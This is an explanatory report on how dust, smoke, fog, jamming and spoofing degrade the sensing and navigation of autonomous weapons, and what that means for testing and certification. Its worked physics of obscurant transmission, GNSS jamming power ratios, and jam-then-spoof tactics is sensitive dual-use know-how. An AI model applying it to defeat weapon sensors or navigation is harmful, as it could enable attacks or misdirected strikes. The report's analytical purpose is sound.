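# Degraded sensing in autonomous weapon systems: dust, smoke, jamming and deception, and what they mean for certification

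## Autonomous weapons, their sensors and the tests they take

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Its software identifies targets by combining data from cameras, radar and similar sensors with the weapon's own position, which a navigation system supplies. Degraded sensing is any loss or falsification of this data. It can result from weather and dust, or from an opponent's deliberate use of smoke, radio interference or dummy targets.

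People who build guided weapons are familiar with degraded sensing. An autonomous weapon, however, can attack without anyone first looking at the sensor picture. The officials who certify it as fit to field (most countries call this approval or release) therefore have to judge in advance how it will behave when the picture is bad. Part of their evidence comes from simulations, which often leave out dust and interference.

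### Who selects the target

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, "once activated, [it] can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying an object, or a specific group of objects, for attack. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers work with robots, describes this as the most commonly cited definition, though not a universally accepted one. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) said that international forums still had no agreed definition. By November, *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) cited one from a United Nations expert group. That definition largely follows the US wording but covers only lethal systems.

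The definition depends on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the machine is, so even quite simple devices qualify. Lundgren and Wood count missiles that home on radar transmitters, systems that shoot down incoming missiles, and even landmines, which the Department exempts from its directive. They consider this breadth a fault because it groups weapons that raise different questions. It is less of a problem for the study of sensing, because simple and complex sensors can both give false readings, and the weapon may act on them before anyone notices.

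A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, should engage only the targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense still allows it to find and track potential targets on its own, point them out to the operator, time the shot, and perform terminal guidance, which means homing in on the target in the last part of the flight. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone that circles until it has a target and then dives into it). In earlier versions, an operator largely piloted the drone and gave up control only for the final dive. If the data link failed, the drone could keep pursuing the target it had already been given.

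Missiles that find their target only after launch are harder to classify. The Department counts them as semi-autonomous when crews follow procedures meant to ensure that, when the seeker (the sensor in the missile's nose) switches on, the only targets within its reach are the ones the operator selected. The classification therefore depends on accurate navigation. If the missile arrives away from where its crew expected, other vehicles may be in view, and it may home on one the operator did not select.

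Just Security raises a related difficulty. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to take cover before the drones arrive. The difficulty is whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one. The directive's glossary rules out the loosest reading, because a particular model of tank does not count as a specific target group. It does not settle whether a group that has broken up is still the group the commander approved.

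Some autonomous weapons have a supervisor, an operator who can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Supervising a distant weapon requires a working radio link, which an opponent can jam by drowning the signal with a stronger one. Jamming is a hazard to autonomous weapons, but it is also a reason to build them. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on the different military uses of AI, describes weapons that hold autonomy in reserve in case that link drops. When an opponent jams such a weapon, the choice of target can pass from the operator to the software.

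How many such weapons exist is disputed. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that seeks out radar transmitters, arguably meets the American definition. Russia's V2U is the usual recent example. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and according to Just Security it can reportedly carry out a whole engagement alone. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, with the V2U coming closest, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. A Ukrainian drone programmer interviewed in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* spoke of "task-level autonomy", meaning that software does the tracking or the final approach but not the whole job. Public test results for fully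 autonomous weapons are correspondingly scarce, and most evidence on degraded sensing comes from ordinary guided weapons and civilian machines.

### One engagement, step by step

Soldiers call the sequence from first sighting to attack a kill chain, though versions vary. *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (2026), a paper on defence against drones, lists seven steps: prevention, detection, tracking, classification, a judgement of intent, engagement and a later analysis of the wreckage. An attacking weapon needs the steps from detection to engagement. One example is a drone that looks for military vehicles along a stretch of road.

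In the first step, sensing, the drone's camera turns light into a grid of brightness values many times a second, while its navigation system records the camera's position and direction. All the later steps use this data.

Detection is the step at which software separates objects in an image from the background. To be detected, a vehicle has to differ from the road in brightness, warmth or movement. Engineers also set a detection threshold. A low threshold makes the software flag rocks and shadows, and a high one makes it miss vehicles.

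Classification labels an object as, for example, a tank, lorry or tractor. It needs a detection that frames the object properly and holds enough detail to tell one type from another. A distant vehicle a few pixels across may be easy to detect but impossible to classify. The software usually scores each possible label and picks the highest. *Integrated sensing, communications, and identification for low-altitude economy* (2026), a civilian survey about monitoring drone traffic, separates what a target is from who it is. The same distinction applies to ground vehicles, since correctly labelling a vehicle as a tank does not establish whose tank it is.

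Tracking links detections of the same object across successive images into a path and estimates the object's position and speed. The detections must be frequent enough, and the labels stable enough, that the software does not confuse two vehicles as they pass each other. When a detection is missing, the tracker can predict the object's position for a while, with growing uncertainty. Tracking also helps classification, because several views of one object give the classifier more information. In practice the two run side by side, which is why different authors list them in different orders.

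At the decision step, software checks the labelled track against the limits that people set before launch on target type, area and time. These checks need a reliable label and an accurate map position, so an error in the drone's navigation can invalidate them even when the camera works perfectly. In a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator chooses the target at this step.

The drone needs constantly updated measurements during the attack. As it approaches the target, terminal guidance repeatedly corrects its course using the target's latest direction, so a one-second gap in measurements matters more than it did during the search.

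Errors made early in this chain can pass through later stages undetected, because the decision software typically receives a label, a score and a position, but not the blurred image they came from. Unless the designers also supply a measure of image quality, the software cannot distinguish a confident mistake from a sound identification.

### What the sensors measure

A visible camera measures the light that a scene reflects, so it needs daylight or a lamp. It captures shape, texture and colour, the same cues people use. A single camera shows the direction of an object but does not directly measure its distance. A thermal camera measures the infrared radiation that objects give off because they are warm, so it works in darkness. Most thermal cameras work at wavelengths of either 3 to 5 or 8 to 14 micrometres, roughly five to twenty-five times longer than the middle of the visible range. They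 record differences in apparent temperature, so a running engine stands out, but a vehicle that has stood cold all night may hardly show.

Lidar and radar send out their own signal and wait for the echo. Lidar uses pulses of laser light. If an echo returns after a time *t*, the object is at a distance of *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and we divide by two because the light travels out and back. A delay of one millionth of a second corresponds to 150 metres. Thousands of pulses in different directions build up a three-dimensional cloud of points, which many self-driving cars use to navigate.

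Radar does the same with radio waves. It also uses the change in the echo's frequency to measure how fast an object is approaching or receding, but its detail is coarse. A radar beam's angular width is about the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna, so a 3-millimetre wave from a 10-centimetre antenna spreads to about 30 metres across at one kilometre. Processing can sharpen the result, but a radar small enough for a missile seldom produces anything close to photographic detail. The *Integrated sensing, communications, and identification for low-altitude economy* survey suggests pairing radar, which is unaffected by weather and lighting, with a camera, which captures appearance. This is sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate.

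The next two devices measure the weapon's own movement and provide no information about the target. A satellite navigation receiver (GPS is the American system) picks up time-stamped radio signals from satellites and calculates its distance to each from the signal's delay. It needs four satellites, three to fix its position and a fourth to correct the error in its clock.

An inertial unit contains accelerometers and gyroscopes, which measure acceleration and rotation. Software adds up these measurements from a known starting position to estimate where the weapon is. The unit needs no outside signal, so it is immune to jamming, but small errors accumulate. An uncorrected constant error *b* in measured acceleration produces a position error of ½*bt*² after a time *t*. If *b* is a thousandth of the pull of gravity, the position error is about 18 metres after one minute and about 1.8 kilometres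 after ten. Designers therefore pair the unit with satellite navigation, and each satellite fix resets the drift.

Although the radio link is not strictly a sensor, it carries pictures to the operator and commands back, which makes human sight part of the sensing chain. The CSIS paper *Defining Autonomy* calls this link the one critical weakness that today's uncrewed systems share.

Few weapons carry all of these sensors. A speaker in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* describes how builders add automatic navigation and target recognition to a small drone by attaching a module that is sometimes just a camera and a chip. Such a drone has little else to rely on when its camera can't see.

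### Four stages of testing

Developers usually start with cheaper tests, such as software simulation, and move on to more realistic ones. A software simulation represents the terrain, the vehicles, the air, the sensor and the weapon's flight entirely in code. Engineers can run thousands of engagements overnight, including ones too dangerous to stage. Passing means that the software reached the required scores in the scenarios written for the simulation.

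A hardware-in-the-loop test puts real components into that artificial world. Engineers mount the actual seeker or flight computer on a bench, often on a table that tilts and turns as the airframe would, and feed it a projected heat image or synthetic satellite signals. The components pass if they process the inputs in time and produce the right steering commands, with the noise and delay of real electronics. This tests the weapon more strictly than simulation does, but it does not test whether the projected scene resembles a battlefield.

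In a developmental test, the weapon flies on an instrumented range. The staff know where every target stands, record the weather, and often change one condition at a time to trace a fault to its cause. A pass means that the weapon met its written specification in the conditions on those days. In an operational test, ordinary troops then use the weapon on a mission against people playing the enemy. The aim is to find out whether a unit can do its job with the weapon and keep it working. The Department of Defense requires both kinds of test for autonomous weapons.

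The stages do not always run in order. A failure on the range sends engineers back to the simulator, and so does a software change after fielding. American practice is also changing. In September 2026 the Pentagon began Project Agincourt, a plan for a separate autonomous warfare command. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists one office for developmental testing and a joint task force for operational testing. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* covers a letter in which the project's leaders wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale". The letter gives no start date for operational tests, so it is not yet clear what a pass will mean under the new arrangement.

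### The drone on the road

Suppose that in simulation, where the air was clear, the drone searching the road reliably found military vehicles and left tractors alone. On its first real mission, a column of lorries is moving along a dry track, and the dust behind them hides all but the first. The camera still delivers images on time, but detections come and go, the tracker fills the gaps by prediction, and the classifier keeps scoring whatever brown shape it receives. Then a jammer near the road blocks the satellite signals and the radio link. The drone falls back on its inertial unit, which begins to drift, so the software places the edge of the permitted area slightly off. The operator, who might have seen that the second shape was a tractor, has no picture and cannot call off the attack.

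No component has broken. The drone may attack a lorry, attack the tractor, or circle until its battery runs out. Its commander cannot predict which from the simulation results, because no run included dust or a jammer.

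## How dust, smoke and fog weaken a sensor's signal

The dust behind the first lorry blocked some of the light travelling from the second lorry to the drone's camera. It also sent the camera sunlight that had not reflected off any lorry. Smoke and fog do the same. Engineers call such airborne particles an obscurant, whether they are natural or released on purpose. How much they degrade the signal depends on the size of the particles, the amount in the way and the sensor.

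Much of the public data dates from the Cold War. The Department of Defense's *Quantitative Description of Obscuration Factors for Electro-Optical and Millimeter Wave Systems* (1986) is a handbook for engineers who design sights, laser rangefinders and guided missiles. The sensors it describes are out of date, but its coefficients are still useful because the physics of how particles scatter light hasn't changed. Newer measurements come mostly from unarmed research robots and civilian vehicles.

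### Particle size and wavelength

A particle can absorb light, turning it into heat, or scatter it in another direction. The combined loss is called extinction. Water vapour and carbon dioxide in the air also absorb light, and they block so much of the infrared that thermal cameras work only in the bands where clear air lets most of it through.

How strongly a particle scatters depends on its size relative to the wavelength. A particle much smaller than the wavelength scatters very little, and the amount falls with the fourth power of the wavelength, so doubling the wavelength cuts the scattering to a sixteenth. A water droplet about the same size as the wavelength can remove as much light as would fall on four times its cross-section. A much larger particle removes about as much as would fall on twice its cross-section, and this amount hardly changes with wavelength.

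How much a cloud weakens a sensor's signal depends partly on the size of its particles relative to the sensor's wavelength. The droplets in haze and oil smoke are about the size of a wavelength of visible light, so they obscure an ordinary camera's view but leave a thermal camera largely unaffected. Fog droplets measure roughly 1 to 10 micrometres, which overlaps with thermal wavelengths, so fog hinders both cameras. Dust grains vary widely in size, and many are at least as large as a thermal wavelength, so a thermal camera sees through dust hardly better than an ordinary one. A 94-gigahertz radar has a wavelength of about 3 millimetres, so dust grains are too small to weaken its signal much, but raindrops and snowflakes are large enough to do so.

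### The transmission law

Imagine a cloud cut into thin slices. Each slice removes the same fraction of whatever light reaches it, so the light falls off exponentially:

T = exp(−αCL)

T is the transmission, the fraction of the signal that gets through. C is the concentration of particles in grams per cubic metre, and L is the length of the path through the cloud in metres. The coefficient α, in square metres per gram, is in effect the area of shadow that one gram of particles casts at a given wavelength. If 50 metres of smoke lets half the light through, 100 metres of the same smoke lets through a quarter.

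The product CL is the mass of particles in a column one metre square between the sensor and the target. A cloud 200 metres deep weakens the signal as much as a cloud of the same particles that is twice as dense and 100 metres deep.

To find α, experimenters measure the other three quantities. Dobbins, Mulholland and Bryner burned crude oil, led the smoke into a chamber and shone light of 450, 630 and 1,000 nanometres through it along a one-metre path. They monitored the mass and number of the particles for 90 to 120 minutes as the smoke aged. Researchers measure soot's extinction this way because the particles are irregular clumps, and calculations of their extinction depend heavily on the refractive index, whose value is disputed.

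The law holds for a single wavelength, but a camera collects a whole band. In an example from the Department of Defense handbook, one kilometre of air passes 10 per cent of the radiation in half of the band and 90 per cent in the other half, an average of 50 per cent. Applying the law to that average predicts 25 per cent at two kilometres. The true figure is 41 per cent, because almost none of the radiation in the first half of the band gets that far, while most of the radiation in the second half does. Tests at one range can therefore mislead engineers about another, even in uniform air.

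### Why contrast matters more than brightness

A longer exposure corrects a dim picture but doesn't restore contrast lost to haze, because it brightens the haze along with the target.

Let C_0 be the target's contrast close up, meaning the difference in brightness between the target and its background, divided by the brightness of the background. A cloud multiplies both brightnesses by T, and so shrinks the difference between them to T times its old value. It also scatters stray light towards the camera, and this veil falls equally on target and background. If the cloud is as bright as the sky at the horizon, the veil amounts to (1 − T) times the brightness of the sky. Dividing the smaller difference by the brighter background gives the contrast at range:

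C_R = C_0 / [1 + S(1/T − 1)]

S is the ratio of sky brightness to ground brightness, and its value matters a great deal. The table applies typical values from the Department of Defense handbook to a single cloud with a transmission of 0.3.

| Sky and ground | S | Share of contrast left |
|---|---|---|
| Clear sky, fresh snow | 0.2 | 68% |
| Overcast, fresh snow | 1 | 30% |
| Clear sky, desert | 1.4 | 23% |
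| Clear sky, forest | 5 | 8% |
| Overcast, desert | 7 | 6% |
| Overcast, forest | 25 | 2% |

A camera that works through a given smoke cloud over snow may show nothing through the same cloud over woodland on an overcast day. A test report that gives only the density of the smoke therefore omits the background and lighting, which also affect the result.

A camera facing the sun also collects far more stray light than one with the sun behind it, because particles as large as the wavelength or larger scatter light mostly forwards. A drone could therefore lose sight of a vehicle on one approach but see it clearly from the opposite side. The formula also assumes that the cloud is as bright as the horizon sky. A separate bank of smoke may be brighter or darker, so engineers have to use the brightness of the smoke itself.

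Software can use the same relation in reverse, to estimate transmission from camera images. The robot in *FIRE-LIVWO* (2026), a civilian project on navigation in smoke and dust, does this and relies less on its camera and more on its radar when the estimate falls too low.

### Oil smoke and dust on the same path

A 100-metre path through a cloud holding 0.01 grams of particles per cubic metre has a CL of 1 gram per square metre. For the smokes then in American stocks, including oil smoke, the Department of Defense handbook gives coefficients of 3.66 square metres per gram or more in visible light. In the thermal band from 8 to 12 micrometres, the coefficient for oil smoke is only 0.02. For dust from explosions, the coefficients are about 0.3 in visible light and 0.26 in the thermal band. The table gives the transmission through this cloud and through one ten times as dense.

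| Cloud | Visible camera | Thermal camera |
|---|---|---|
| Oil smoke, 1 g/m² | below 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Dust, 1 g/m² | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Oil smoke, 10 g/m² | practically 0 | 0.82 |
| Dust, 10 g/m² | 0.05 | 0.07 |

One gram of oil smoke per square metre blinds the visible camera but barely affects the thermal camera. The same amount of dust has little effect on either, because its coarse grains have little surface area for their weight. For grains much larger than the wavelength, α is roughly 3/(2ρr), where ρ is the density of the material and r is the radius of the grain, so making the grains ten times as wide cuts α to a tenth.

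Dust can still block most of the signal because there is so much of it. In the handbook's calculated example of an artillery barrage, the line of sight contains about 17 grams of dust per square metre, which lets through only about 1 per cent of the radiation in both thermal bands. Switching from a visible to a thermal camera works well in oil smoke but poorly in heavy dust.

In the same handbook's example for a thermal sight, a tank half a kilometre away is 1.8 degrees warmer than its surroundings. At the sight, the difference is about 1.7 degrees with or without a gram of oil smoke per square metre in between, and the calculated chance of recognising the tank stays at 100 per cent. With 10 grams of dust per square metre instead, the difference drops to about 0.13 degrees. A sensitive camera might still detect a faint warm patch, but it needs a larger temperature difference to resolve fine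 detail, so the outline that distinguishes a tank from a lorry disappears first.

### Clouds that are warm themselves

A cloud emits no visible light, but it does emit infrared, which a thermal camera detects. Any particle that absorbs infrared also emits it, in an amount that depends on its temperature.

If a cloud is 20 degrees warmer than the scene behind it, has a transmission of 0.8, and loses signal only through absorption, it adds a glow equivalent to about 4 degrees and reduces the tank's 1.8-degree contrast with its background to 1.4. An even glow would brighten the whole image equally and leave the tank visible. But real clouds are patchy, and patches that differ by a few degrees are as conspicuous as the tank.

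Some military smokes come from burning material and start out hot. According to the Department of Defense handbook, the cloud from one phosphorus shell averaged about 55 °C two seconds after the burst and about 22 °C after fifteen seconds. Until it cools, the cloud can both hide a real target and look like one. In heavy obscuration a thermal sight shows only bright and dark spots, and a hot spot in the smoke may resemble an engine. The operator must then take longer, miss more targets or accept more false alarms. The same trade-off applies to software that sets its own detection threshold.

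How far a person can see through fog is a poor guide to how far a thermal camera can, because the camera's range depends on the size of the droplets. Fog that forms when moist air drifts over colder ground shortens that range more than fog that forms on a clear, still night, even if both cut human sight to the same distance. The visibility figure in a weather report is therefore not enough to show that a thermal seeker has passed a test in fog. Rain and snow weaken the signal at its source by evening out the temperature differences between a vehicle and its surroundings.

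### Two-way loss and false echoes in lidar

Lidar light crosses the cloud twice, on its way to the target and back. If the cloud transmits 30 per cent of the light each way, the lidar receives 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, of the echo it would get in clear air.

The particles also return echoes of their own. *Multiview Attenuation Estimation and Correction* (2017), a mathematical paper on how to correct for such losses, gives the strength of the signal from particles at distance x as proportional to

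(β/x²) × exp(−2∫γ dx)

β measures how strongly the particles at x scatter light back. γ is the loss per metre, written αC in the transmission law, and the integral adds up this loss along the path. The factor of 2 is there because the light crosses the cloud twice. The x² in the denominator means that echoes weaken with the square of distance, so dust at 6 metres gains a factor of 25 over an object at 30 metres from distance alone. If the cloud's transmission is 0.3, the double crossing weakens the object's echo by a further factor of 11. The dust can then produce an equal echo while scattering back less than one 250th as much light as the object.

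*Modelling of LIDAR sensor disturbances by solid airborne particles* (2021) reports an experiment with two automotive lidars. The experimenters released clouds of flour, cement and calcium carbonate, varied their volume and density, and filmed them from the front and side to record their shape. In one test setup, the cloud was 6 metres from the sensor, in a scene with a car, a truck and a person. Light reflected by the dust dazzled the lidar, but less so when the cloud was farther from the sensor.

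A pulse can hit dust first and a solid object later, so many lidars let the user choose which echo to keep. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022), an account of a winning team's underground robots, suggests keeping only the strongest echo as a possible remedy for smoke. *Autoware in Construction* (2026), a study of self-driving software on building sites, found that with this setting dense dust near the sensor dominated the data, because the dust returned the strongest echo. The equation accounts for the difference. A wall returns more light than thin smoke in front of it but less than thick dust close to the sensor, so a fixed setting will be wrong in one of these conditions.

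The building-site researchers then tried to identify dust by its weak lidar returns. A vehicle raised a dense cloud in front of some traffic cones and a mannequin. With the lidar set to keep the last echo, nearly all the lowest-intensity points came from dust, or from ground seen through dust, while the cones and mannequin behind it stayed bright. A filter that deletes the faint points removes the false objects. It would also remove a real object that reflects poorly, which might include a dark vehicle behind thick dust, but the trial did not test that case.

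### What radar keeps and what it lacks

Dust and smoke particles are much smaller than a radar wavelength, so they barely affect the signal. For oil smoke, the Department of Defense handbook gives an extinction coefficient of 0.001 square metres per gram at 94 gigahertz, so even 10 grams of smoke per square metre lets 99 per cent of the signal through.

Solid debris from an exploding shell can still briefly interrupt a radar's line of sight. For a 155-millimetre shell, the effect is strong at the centre of the burst and negligible 15 to 20 metres to the side. The civilian survey on monitoring drone traffic described radar as unaffected by weather. That is fair for dust, but rain and snow absorb and scatter millimetre waves, and the echo from drizzle can seriously mask a target.

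Radar can help a robot track its position in smoke that makes lidar fail. *AF-RLIO* (2025) compared four methods of estimating position on a Jackal, a small wheeled robot carrying a lidar and a forward-facing radar, as it drove through dense smoke from outdoor generators. FAST-LIO2, which relies on lidar, failed as soon as it met smoke and ended with a position error of 12.8 metres, against 0.55 to 0.67 metres for the three methods that used radar. Yet its error from one step to the next was only slightly larger than theirs, at 0.141 metres against about 0.115. Small errors in the same direction add up, so a machine can go far off course even when its error at each step looks almost normal.

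The lidar also performed poorly beyond the smoke's visible edge and in places the smoke only partly covered. It recovered only gradually as the air cleared.

*Resilient Decentralized Radar-LiDAR-Inertial Odometry in Challenging Subterranean Environments* (2026) describes a similar comparison in a tunnel, using a theatrical fog machine to produce two densities of fog. The lidar's map was worse in light fog than in clear air and worse still in dense fog, and the combined position estimate came to rely mainly on the radars. Theatrical fog consists of water-based droplets. It is safe and a fair substitute for smoke when testing lidars and ordinary cameras. However, tests with it reveal little about how smoke or dust would affect thermal cameras, because water droplets, soot and mineral dust each affect thermal radiation differently.

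All these robots had to find their own position, which requires only a coarse outline of walls and obstacles. A weapon also has to identify its target, and the wide beam of a small radar shows too little of a vehicle's shape for that. *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (2022), a paper on drones for underground search and rescue, mentions that a generative adversarial network, a program trained to produce realistic data, can turn radar echoes into a floor plan that a robot can navigate by. The added sharpness comes partly from the plans the program saw in training. That is acceptable for corridors, since most are alike, but it would be a weak basis for identifying a blurred echo as a tank.

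### Why real clouds are harder than uniform ones

The transmission law describes a cloud by a single number, CL, but a real cloud changes from second to second. Suppose the dust on the line of sight alternates between nothing and 20 grams per square metre, spending half the time at each. The average is 10 grams per square metre, for which the thermal camera's transmission was 0.07. Transmission through the alternating cloud is 1 half the time and about 0.005 the other half, so it averages 0.5, about seven times the figure for a steady cloud with the same average dust. This may help during the search, because the camera can see clearly through the gaps. During terminal guidance, the periods when dust blocks the view matter more.

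Smoke is uneven for much of the time it lasts. According to the Department of Defense handbook, each source first produces its own streamer, the streamers then overlap into an irregular bank, and the smoke later becomes uniform before it thins out.

The position of the cloud can matter as much as its density. In the handbook's worked example, a soldier marks a target with a laser and a laser-guided weapon steers towards the reflection. The soldier has a clear view and can mark the target, but artillery dust lies between the target and the weapon. Only about 0.3 per cent of the laser light survives the whole journey, so the weapon may never detect the mark. An operator's clear view from one place is therefore not evidence that a weapon approaching from another can detect the target.

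Vehicles and helicopters often raise their own clouds of dust or snow. The dust behind a vehicle grows roughly in proportion to its speed and to the share of fine silt in the soil, so a column that speeds up hides itself better. Helicopters raise clouds with the air their rotors push down, which pilots call a brownout over dust and a whiteout over snow. In American trials over dry, fresh snow, a UH-1H helicopter raised a cloud 100 metres across when it was within 3 metres of the ground, and none at a height of around 50 metres. Old, grainy snow produced much smaller clouds, so these trials probably came close to the worst case. In one of the trials, the experimenters also tested millimetre-wave radar and noted no appreciable loss. In older measurements around a hovering H-21, a helicopter with two rotors, the dust was densest directly below the area where the circles of the rotor blades overlapped,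 so a sensor's view could depend on where it was mounted on the aircraft.

Small drones face this problem underground, where, according to *UAVs Beneath the Surface*, any movement in a mine stirs up the layer of fine dirt. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, built such hazards into the course for its Subterranean Challenge, which sent teams of robots to search tunnels, urban underground spaces and caves. *NeBula* (2021), by another of the competing teams, lists dust, fog, mist, water and smoke among the obstacles. In the final, motion sensors set off smoke machines as robots approached. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* reports that the smoke hid good visual landmarks and that the software also picked out details in the smoke and tried to follow them. Such false landmarks are worse than none because they drift, and the robot navigates by points that should stay fixed.

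Dust that settles on a sensor remains after the cloud has gone. Grains on a camera's front window are too close to be in focus, so they spread a haze over the whole picture instead of appearing as specks. The haze turns to glare when the sun is ahead. On a lidar, the film of dust weakens each pulse on the way out and again on the way back. A weapon's sensors can therefore still perform poorly after it flies out of a dust cloud into clear air. Testers who clean the window between flights will miss this.

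Real smoke also makes trials hard to score. In *LiDAR Teach, Radar Repeat* (2026), researchers recorded a route by lidar on a clear day, filled a 20-by-20-metre area with dense smoke and had a robot repeat the route by radar. The smoke badly degraded the lidar data but did not affect the radar data. The mapping method that normally supplies the robot's true path was also unreliable in the smoke, so the researchers had to align the two routes by their start, end and matching points in between. This showed that the paths were very close together, but it did not give an independent measure of the error.

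*SmokeSeer* (2025), a project on removing smoke from images, ran into the same obstacle with cameras. Working with a county fire department, the researchers flew a drone with a colour and a thermal camera through real smoke. The wind moved the smoke unpredictably, the drone's motion blurred the images and the two cameras did not line up exactly. Their simulated scenes had none of these difficulties. Nobody knew what each real image would have looked like without the smoke, so the paper's numerical scores come only from the simulated scenes.

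## How jamming and spoofing cut off navigation, radar and control

Smoke that blocks a camera's view barely affects radio waves, so a drone inside a smoke cloud can still receive satellite signals and its operator's commands. An opponent needs a transmitter to jam these signals or spoof them, which means sending false ones that the receiver accepts as real.

Most research on detecting jamming and spoofing is civilian. The combat evidence comes from Ukraine, and most of it concerns guided shells and bombs, or drones whose operators choose the target, rather than autonomous weapons.

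### Why satellite navigation is easy to jam

GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres above the Earth, and their signals spread over a large part of its surface, so very little power reaches any one antenna. *Truetime XLi sat signal levels (dBW to dBc/SNR conversion question)* (2019), a thread on a mailing list about precise timekeeping, gives the minimum power on arrival as −158.5 dBW (−128.5 dBm), or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts.

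A GPS signal arrives weaker than the noise of the receiver's own electronics. The receiver can still detect it because the signal follows a pattern known in advance. According to *IS-GPS-200N* (2022), the official specification of the GPS signal, the civilian pattern has 1,023 steps and repeats every thousandth of a second. The receiver multiplies everything it receives by its own copy of the pattern and adds up the results. The steps of the real signal reinforce each other, while noise mostly cancels out. This process strengthens the signal relative to the noise about a thousandfold, or 30 dB, and also works against a jammer's noise.

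The jamming-to-signal ratio is the power of the jammer's signal at the receiver divided by the power of the wanted signal there. In free space, with antennas that favour no direction, the jammer's power at the receiver is

J = P × (λ / 4πR)²

P is the power the jammer transmits, λ is the wavelength and R is the distance. The main civilian GPS signal has a wavelength of 0.19 metres. A one-watt transmitter, comparable to a small handheld radio, delivers about 2.3 × 10⁻¹² watts, or −86.4 dBm, at 10 kilometres. The jamming-to-signal ratio is about 42 dB, so the jammer's signal is some 16,000 times as strong as the satellite's.

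The pattern matching offsets about 30 of those 42 dB. A good receiver can offset more by summing the signal over a longer time, but a jammer can also be closer or more powerful. At one kilometre, the same one-watt transmitter has a 62 dB advantage.

Terrain can reduce this advantage to almost nothing. At GPS frequencies, radio travels in nearly straight lines, so hills and the horizon block it. Over smooth ground, a ground-level transmitter can reach a drone at an altitude of 100 metres from about 40 kilometres away, and a bomb at 10,000 metres from about 400 kilometres. A bomb released from high up may therefore be exposed to the signal for its whole fall, even where a ridge might completely shield a low drone.

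Satellites are overhead and most jammers are on the ground, so an antenna that receives poorly from below weakens the jamming more than the satellite signals. A receiver with several antennas can also combine their signals so that whatever arrives from the jammer's direction cancels out. *GNSS Jammer and Spoofer Mitigation via Multi-Antenna Processing* (2025) applies this approach to simulated satellite signals. The number of directions an array can cancel is at most one fewer than its number of antennas, so several jammers spread around the weapon can overwhelm a small array.

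### Jamming removes a position, spoofing supplies a false one

When a receiver is jammed, it indicates that it has no position or only a poor one, so the weapon's software can switch to another method. Spoofing makes the receiver output a wrong position without raising an alarm. If a spoofed drone calculates its position as 500 metres east of where it really is, it will also place everything it sees 500 metres too far east. A tractor 300 metres outside the western edge of the permitted area will then appear to be 200 metres inside it.

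Civilian signals are vulnerable to spoofing because their format is public and they usually lack authentication, a built-in proof of where a signal came from. *Self-Supervised Federated GNSS Spoofing Detection with Opportunistic Data* (2025) explains that spoofing would still be possible with authentication, since an attacker can rebroadcast genuine signals with a delay. A receiver with an accurate clock may detect the sudden jump in time, but some forms of delay change the calculated position without changing the time. American military receivers can use an encrypted pattern, the Y-code, which an opponent cannot forge from the public specification but could still rebroadcast.

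Attackers often jam a receiver first, so that it loses the real satellite signals, and then transmit false ones. A short outage followed by a strong, clean signal can therefore be a sign of spoofing. Software that returns to satellite navigation as soon as the receiver reports a good position would miss this sign.

*GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025), a civilian study, distinguishes jamming from spoofing by comparing the total power received in the band with the strength of the satellite signal relative to noise. As jamming gets stronger, total power rises and relative signal strength falls correspondingly. Under spoofing, relative signal strength stays higher than expected for that much power. The researchers measured the effect of different jamming levels in a laboratory and recorded undisturbed signals for 24 hours at Stanford, California.

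The method could wrongly flag a powerful new satellite signal in the same band as interference. It would also be harder to use on a weapon than on a fixed antenna. As the weapon rolls and dives, its antenna points at different parts of the sky, so the signal strength changes even when no opponent is interfering.

Ships and airliners broadcast the positions they calculate, and *GPU-accelerated Direct Geolocation of GNSS Interference* (2025) describes how anomalies in these broadcasts reveal widespread jamming and spoofing. A weapon that keeps radio silence sends no such broadcasts, so outsiders cannot use them to see that its position is wrong. It has to find the error itself, usually by comparing its satellite position with the one from its inertial unit. This comparison catches a sudden jump of a kilometre, but it may miss a false position that drifts slowly enough to stay within the inertial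 unit's own margin of error.

### Radar and the operator's link

A radar's signal has to reach the target and return, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance. Jamming from the target travels only one way, so it weakens with the square. As the radar gets closer, the echo therefore grows faster than the jamming. *Burn-Through / Crossover Range*, a chapter of an American naval handbook on electronic warfare, distinguishes the crossover range, where the echo and the jamming are equally strong, from the longer burn-through range, where the jamming is still stronger but no longer by enough to hide the target.

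Suppose the jamming is 100 times as strong as the echo at 10 kilometres, and must be at least four times as strong to hide the target. Burn-through then comes at 2 kilometres and crossover, where the jamming and the echo are equally strong, at 1 kilometre. A missile flying at 600 metres a second would have about three seconds after burn-through to correct its course. A missile's radar is small and fairly weak, which shortens the burn-through distance further.

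Some jammers send back altered copies of the radar's own pulses instead of noise, so the radar measures a false distance or speed for the target. As with spoofing, the measurement looks clean even though it is false, and getting closer does not necessarily correct it.

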